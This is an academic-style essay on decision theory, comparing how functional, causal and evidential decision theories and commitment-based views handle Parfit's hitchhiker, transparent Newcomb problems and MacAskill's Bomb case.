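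Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that such agents suffer because they can't bind themselves, not because they choose badly. But the lack of an ability that would have saved a traveller doesn't necessarily explain her death. A traveller who could bind herself would survive, but as Greene points out, so would one who could charm the driver into taking her for free, and nobody would explain the other travellers' deaths by their lack of charm.

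The third and fourth premises are harder to defend. At the cash machine, both options start from the same position, and refusing leaves the traveller 1,000 richer than paying. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, argues in his critique of it, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), that we should compare the options this way. In his view, we should ask which theory gives better results in the decisions agents face, however those decisions came about.

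The usual reply is that agents who would refuse to pay rarely reach the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." When a reader raised this point with Schwarz, he agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he denied that this average is the right test of a decision theory, and he admitted that he couldn't prove his own test was better.

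Greene treats the two tests as two experiments. In a drug trial, researchers vary the treatment and hold everything else fixed. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, but has to choose what to vary. If she varies the act, the trial begins at the cash machine, when everyone is already out of the desert, and those assigned to refuse end up 1,000 ahead. If she varies the decision theory, the trial begins when a traveller can first adopt one, before the driver looks at her face, and those assigned a theory that leads to payment end up 979,010 ahead on average. On this account, a causal thinker can endorse paying without believing that payment influences the past, because the theory causes the rescue.

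As controls for the trial, Greene gives every agent accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and excludes cases in which someone rewards or punishes agents just for the theory they follow. A demon who kills everyone who follows CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu medicine wouldn't show that the medicine is useless. This exclusion answers an objection that MacAskill and Schwarz both make. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that parents would be glad to learn that their daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one they wanted to hide from her. MacAskill replies that in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope she followed almost any other theory. The hitchhiker case isn't excluded, because the driver treats everyone who would pay alike, whatever theory they follow.

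A case of Schwarz's is more troublesome because it involves no such hostility. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, so under FDT the man has a child and is miserable. A man in his position who followed CDT would stay childless and happy. A defender of FDT can reply that families who reason like the second man die out, just as hitchhikers who would not pay are left in the desert. But the son's own theory didn't cause his birth. In Greene's trial, where each agent adopts a theory during his own life, the son does better with CDT. The hitchhiker's case differs because the driver examines her, not her ancestors.

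Greene has changed position on such cases. Greene's dissertation proposed "inceptive maximization", under which an agent follows the plan that would have been best from the beginning. It favoured counting from the beginning of everything, so that even predictions made before the agent's birth would matter. By 2018, Greene held that a trial with such predictions tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. The hitchhiker pays under either version, but she can still act on what she learns. If she found out in town that the driver had only guessed, she could keep her money, because no plan would have influenced a guess.

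Greene varies theories and not acts because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. If we hold people's goals fixed and make their abilities, beliefs and luck equal, we might expect the most rational to do best. That is a good reason to want the third premise to be true, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. MacAskill could accept that every such trial shows which theory a traveller should hope to have, and still say that she acts wrongly when she pays. No experiment can refute this, because the two sides predict the same payoffs. They disagree, as Parfit and Gauthier did, about whether an act's rationality depends on the theory that produced it.

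### When both boxes are transparent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by comparing verdicts on two cases. They claim that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent, because in each case someone gives up 1,000 after a prediction of that choice has brought her 1,000,000.

The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If we add 1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs, which changes no comparison, a rescued payer gets 1,000,000, a rescued refuser gets 1,001,000 and anyone left in the desert gets 1,000. The corresponding players in Newcomb's problem get the same sums, provided that a player who sees an empty box takes both boxes. The only difference is that a player who sees an empty box still has a choice, while a traveller left in the desert has none, and this doesn't affect what a player or a traveller should do after a favourable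 forecast.

Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the player should take both boxes. Besides the moral overtones mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the stories draw our attention to different things, money lying in a box in one and someone dying of thirst in the other. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on how a problem is presented.

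This is a fair warning, but it doesn't favour paying. Someone who feels sure about taking both boxes can use the equivalence to conclude that the traveller should refuse, and that only her good manners make this hard to see. Schwarz calls it "insane" to leave the 1,000 behind. He says the same of FDT's advice about blackmail. In his example, a victim can avoid ruin by paying one dollar, once, to a blackmailer who almost never threatens people who would refuse. Under FDT, the victim refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

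One defender replied that the victim shouldn't assume he is real. If he refuses, he is probably only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations, and his refusal protects the real one. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The hitchhiker could say the same at the cash machine with more reason, because a driver who reads faces need not imagine her in enough detail to make her doubt that she is real.

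### Bomb

MacAskill's own counterexample makes following the best policy very unattractive. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation to find out which you would choose. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

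Under FDT, you take Left. A policy of taking Right always costs 100 dollars, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Under CDT and EDT, you take Right and pay the 100 dollars because you can see the bomb.

A follower of TDT still takes the bomb, even if she updates on what she sees before she recomputes the prediction. When she sees the bomb, she learns that either she will take Right and the predictor was correct, or she will take Left and the predictor erred. Unless she was already nearly certain that she would take Left, the first is far more likely. She then reasons that if her output had been "Left", the box would have been empty, so she takes Left by the same procedure that leads her to pay the driver.

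MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option will bring her should choose the option that brings her the most. He thinks any acceptable decision theory must respect this principle.

One defence came from Abram Demski, who commented on a draft. He said that FDT is supposed to do well by the prior for the problem, meaning the probabilities that held before anyone saw a bomb. A long reply below the published essay develops this idea. In the story, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left never meets a bomb. On this view, complaining about the one who does is like calling a bet at such odds foolish because it happened to lose. The reply adds that anyone stating a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, so that we can judge them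 by how they cope with the whole process.

The comparison with gambling overlooks that the person looking at the bomb has not yet chosen, whereas a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it. The person facing the bomb is more like a gambler who has seen the losing card and can still withdraw her stake. The defender has to explain why she shouldn't withdraw it, and can't do that just by pointing out that the original odds were good.

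Another participant, sympathetic to UDT, pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box, then anyone who would take an empty box but now sees a bomb can infer that the predictor erred, so under UDT she takes Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, then a person looking at one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A purely selfish person may reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is simulated and that she will burn if she is real and takes Left, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The participant accepted that the objection therefore has some force for human beings. Somebody else answered that even a selfish person would have bound herself to take Left before opening her eyes, which is true, but is also true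 of Parfit's slave.

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to the hitchhiker. In town, she knows that she has been rescued and what each option will leave her with, so anyone who accepts the principle must say that she should refuse to pay. But people find Bomb compelling because a woman burns to death to save 100 dollars, not because they already accepted the principle. The hitchhiker's position differs in a way that matters here. Anyone who pays at the cash machine was read correctly by the driver and has already been saved by her policy, whereas anyone who takes Left with a bomb in it is the victim of a mistaken prediction and has gained nothing from hers.

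Gauthier's later rule treats the two cases differently. The traveller is better off for having planned to pay, so she pays. The person who sees the bomb would be worse off for having planned to take Left, so she abandons that plan. One can therefore consistently reject FDT because of Bomb and still pay the driver, but not by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who follows the later rule will also almost certainly have to pay 100 dollars to avoid burning if she ever meets MacAskill's predictor.

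### Binding, resolve and loyalty

Several philosophers have looked for a position between Parfit's and Gauthier's by asking how a traveller's earlier plans affect whether it is rational for her to pay. Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" (2010), an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, even if she never had the chance to do so. She compares complete strategies using the beliefs she had before any evidence, and follows the best one. This academic theory is similar to UDT.

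Greene finds a difficulty in the causal version of this theory. Suppose the driver makes his forecast on 1 July. A traveller without any evidence doesn't know the date. Binding herself to pay could save her life if it is before 1 July, but could only cost her money if it is later. With a nearly perfect driver and a price of 1,000, she would want to be bound if she thought the probability that it was before 1 July was more than about 0.001. At a price of 500,000, the probability would have to be more than one half. Whether she should pay would then depend on how many of the possible dates come before the forecast, which seems irrelevant.

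Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" (1990) relies on plans that the agent actually made. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences. One argument for it is that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Another is that we should judge ways of deliberating before we judge acts, and that a beneficial way of deliberating may sometimes lead an agent to act against her current preferences. If resoluteness can be rational, people who pay for devices to bind themselves don't need them, because they could resolve to do the thing and then do it.

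This would remove the obstacle the traveller faces in Parfit's case. A resolute traveller knows that she won't change her mind in town, so she can decide in the desert to pay, and the driver can see that she has. But the argument from not reopening questions applies only as long as she doesn't think about it again. If she stops at the cash machine and asks why she is paying, she needs the second argument, which is close to Gauthier's.

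Andreou also suggests that acts and ways of deliberating seem to conflict only if we judge them by different standards. We can instead judge both as wholes or both moment by moment. In the hitchhiker's case, Parfit judges her disposition by the whole journey but her payment by what follows it. Judged as a whole, being rescued and paying is an excellent course of action. Judged moment by moment, a disposition to pay no longer benefits her once she is in town, and she would do well to lose it. She can therefore be consistent without paying, as long as she judges the payment and the disposition by the same standard.

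The most recent proposal, the once-and-for-all commitment described earlier, drops the claim that paying is rational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) argues that a traveller who has made this "great commitment" still thinks at the cash machine that paying is irrational, but pays because she can't betray her past self. Schmied compares this to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can be enough to get you out of bed even though you don't feel like it. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how to make your later self depart from them. Schmied says that the practical recommendations are the same as FDT's. In a reworked version of Bomb, the committed person takes the bomb after weeping and pacing the room for an hour.

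Wei Dai objected that this concedes too much. He would rather find an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational than tell them to force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one of which people had overlooked. This brings the view closer to Gauthier's, since loyalty to a past self would then be part of being rational.

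Other readers worried about signing such an open-ended commitment. One jokingly asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding 9 dollars out of 10 whenever he split money with somebody. The worry is serious, because "whatever it would have been good to commit to" has no definite content until someone specifies the date and the beliefs to judge it by. Another reader accepted that the commitment helps people avoid bad situations, but denied that anyone who ends up in one should still follow it. Schmied doesn't fully accept the proposal either, and says in a note that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it was meant to bypass.

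### A traveller who never committed

In most versions of the story, the driver asks the hitchhiker whether she will pay, which gives her a chance to make up her mind. Suppose instead that he finds her unconscious. He has known her for years and can forecast with 99% accuracy what she would do if she woke up in town and heard what had happened. She wakes beside the cash machine, having promised nothing and never having thought about such a case. Positions that give the same answer about the ordinary hitchhiker give different answers about whether she should pay here.

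| Position | She resolved in the desert to pay | She wakes in town, having resolved nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's division between disposition and act | Paying is irrational, though the disposition was worth having | The same |
| Gauthier's earlier rule | She pays | She pays, if we judge the plan from before the forecast |
| Gauthier's later rule | She pays | She has no plan to carry out, so she refuses |
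| Resolute choice | She pays | She refuses |
| Cohesive decision theory | She pays, unless the forecast probably came before any date she might be at | The same |
| Success-first theories | She pays | She pays |
| Commitment theory | She pays if her resolve holds | She pays only if she had made the general commitment earlier |

The driver's forecast was just as accurate in the second case, and the hitchhiker's willingness to pay did just as much to save her. If the argument from success is sound, it should make no difference whether she ever put that willingness into words. Greene counts this against resolute choice, which helps only people who have warning of the forecast. McClennen left room to ask what an agent would have resolved if she had thought about it. But if she can act on a resolution she never made, her resolve is no longer what makes it rational to pay, and the position is hard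 to tell apart from Meacham's.

The same result may seem correct to someone who finds it natural to stick to her own past decisions. The woman who wakes in town never decided to pay, so she wouldn't be breaking a past decision by refusing. She may owe the driver thanks, but the case excludes gratitude as a motive.

She could still make the great commitment at the cash machine. Schmied calls making it "tautologically good", but it isn't for her, because a commitment that covers the ride she has just had will cost her 1,000 at once. According to CDT, she would do better to commit only for forecasts that nobody has made yet, like the self-rewriting agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe. Schmied thinks human beings can ignore this complication because nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough for it to matter, but the driver has predicted hers that closely.
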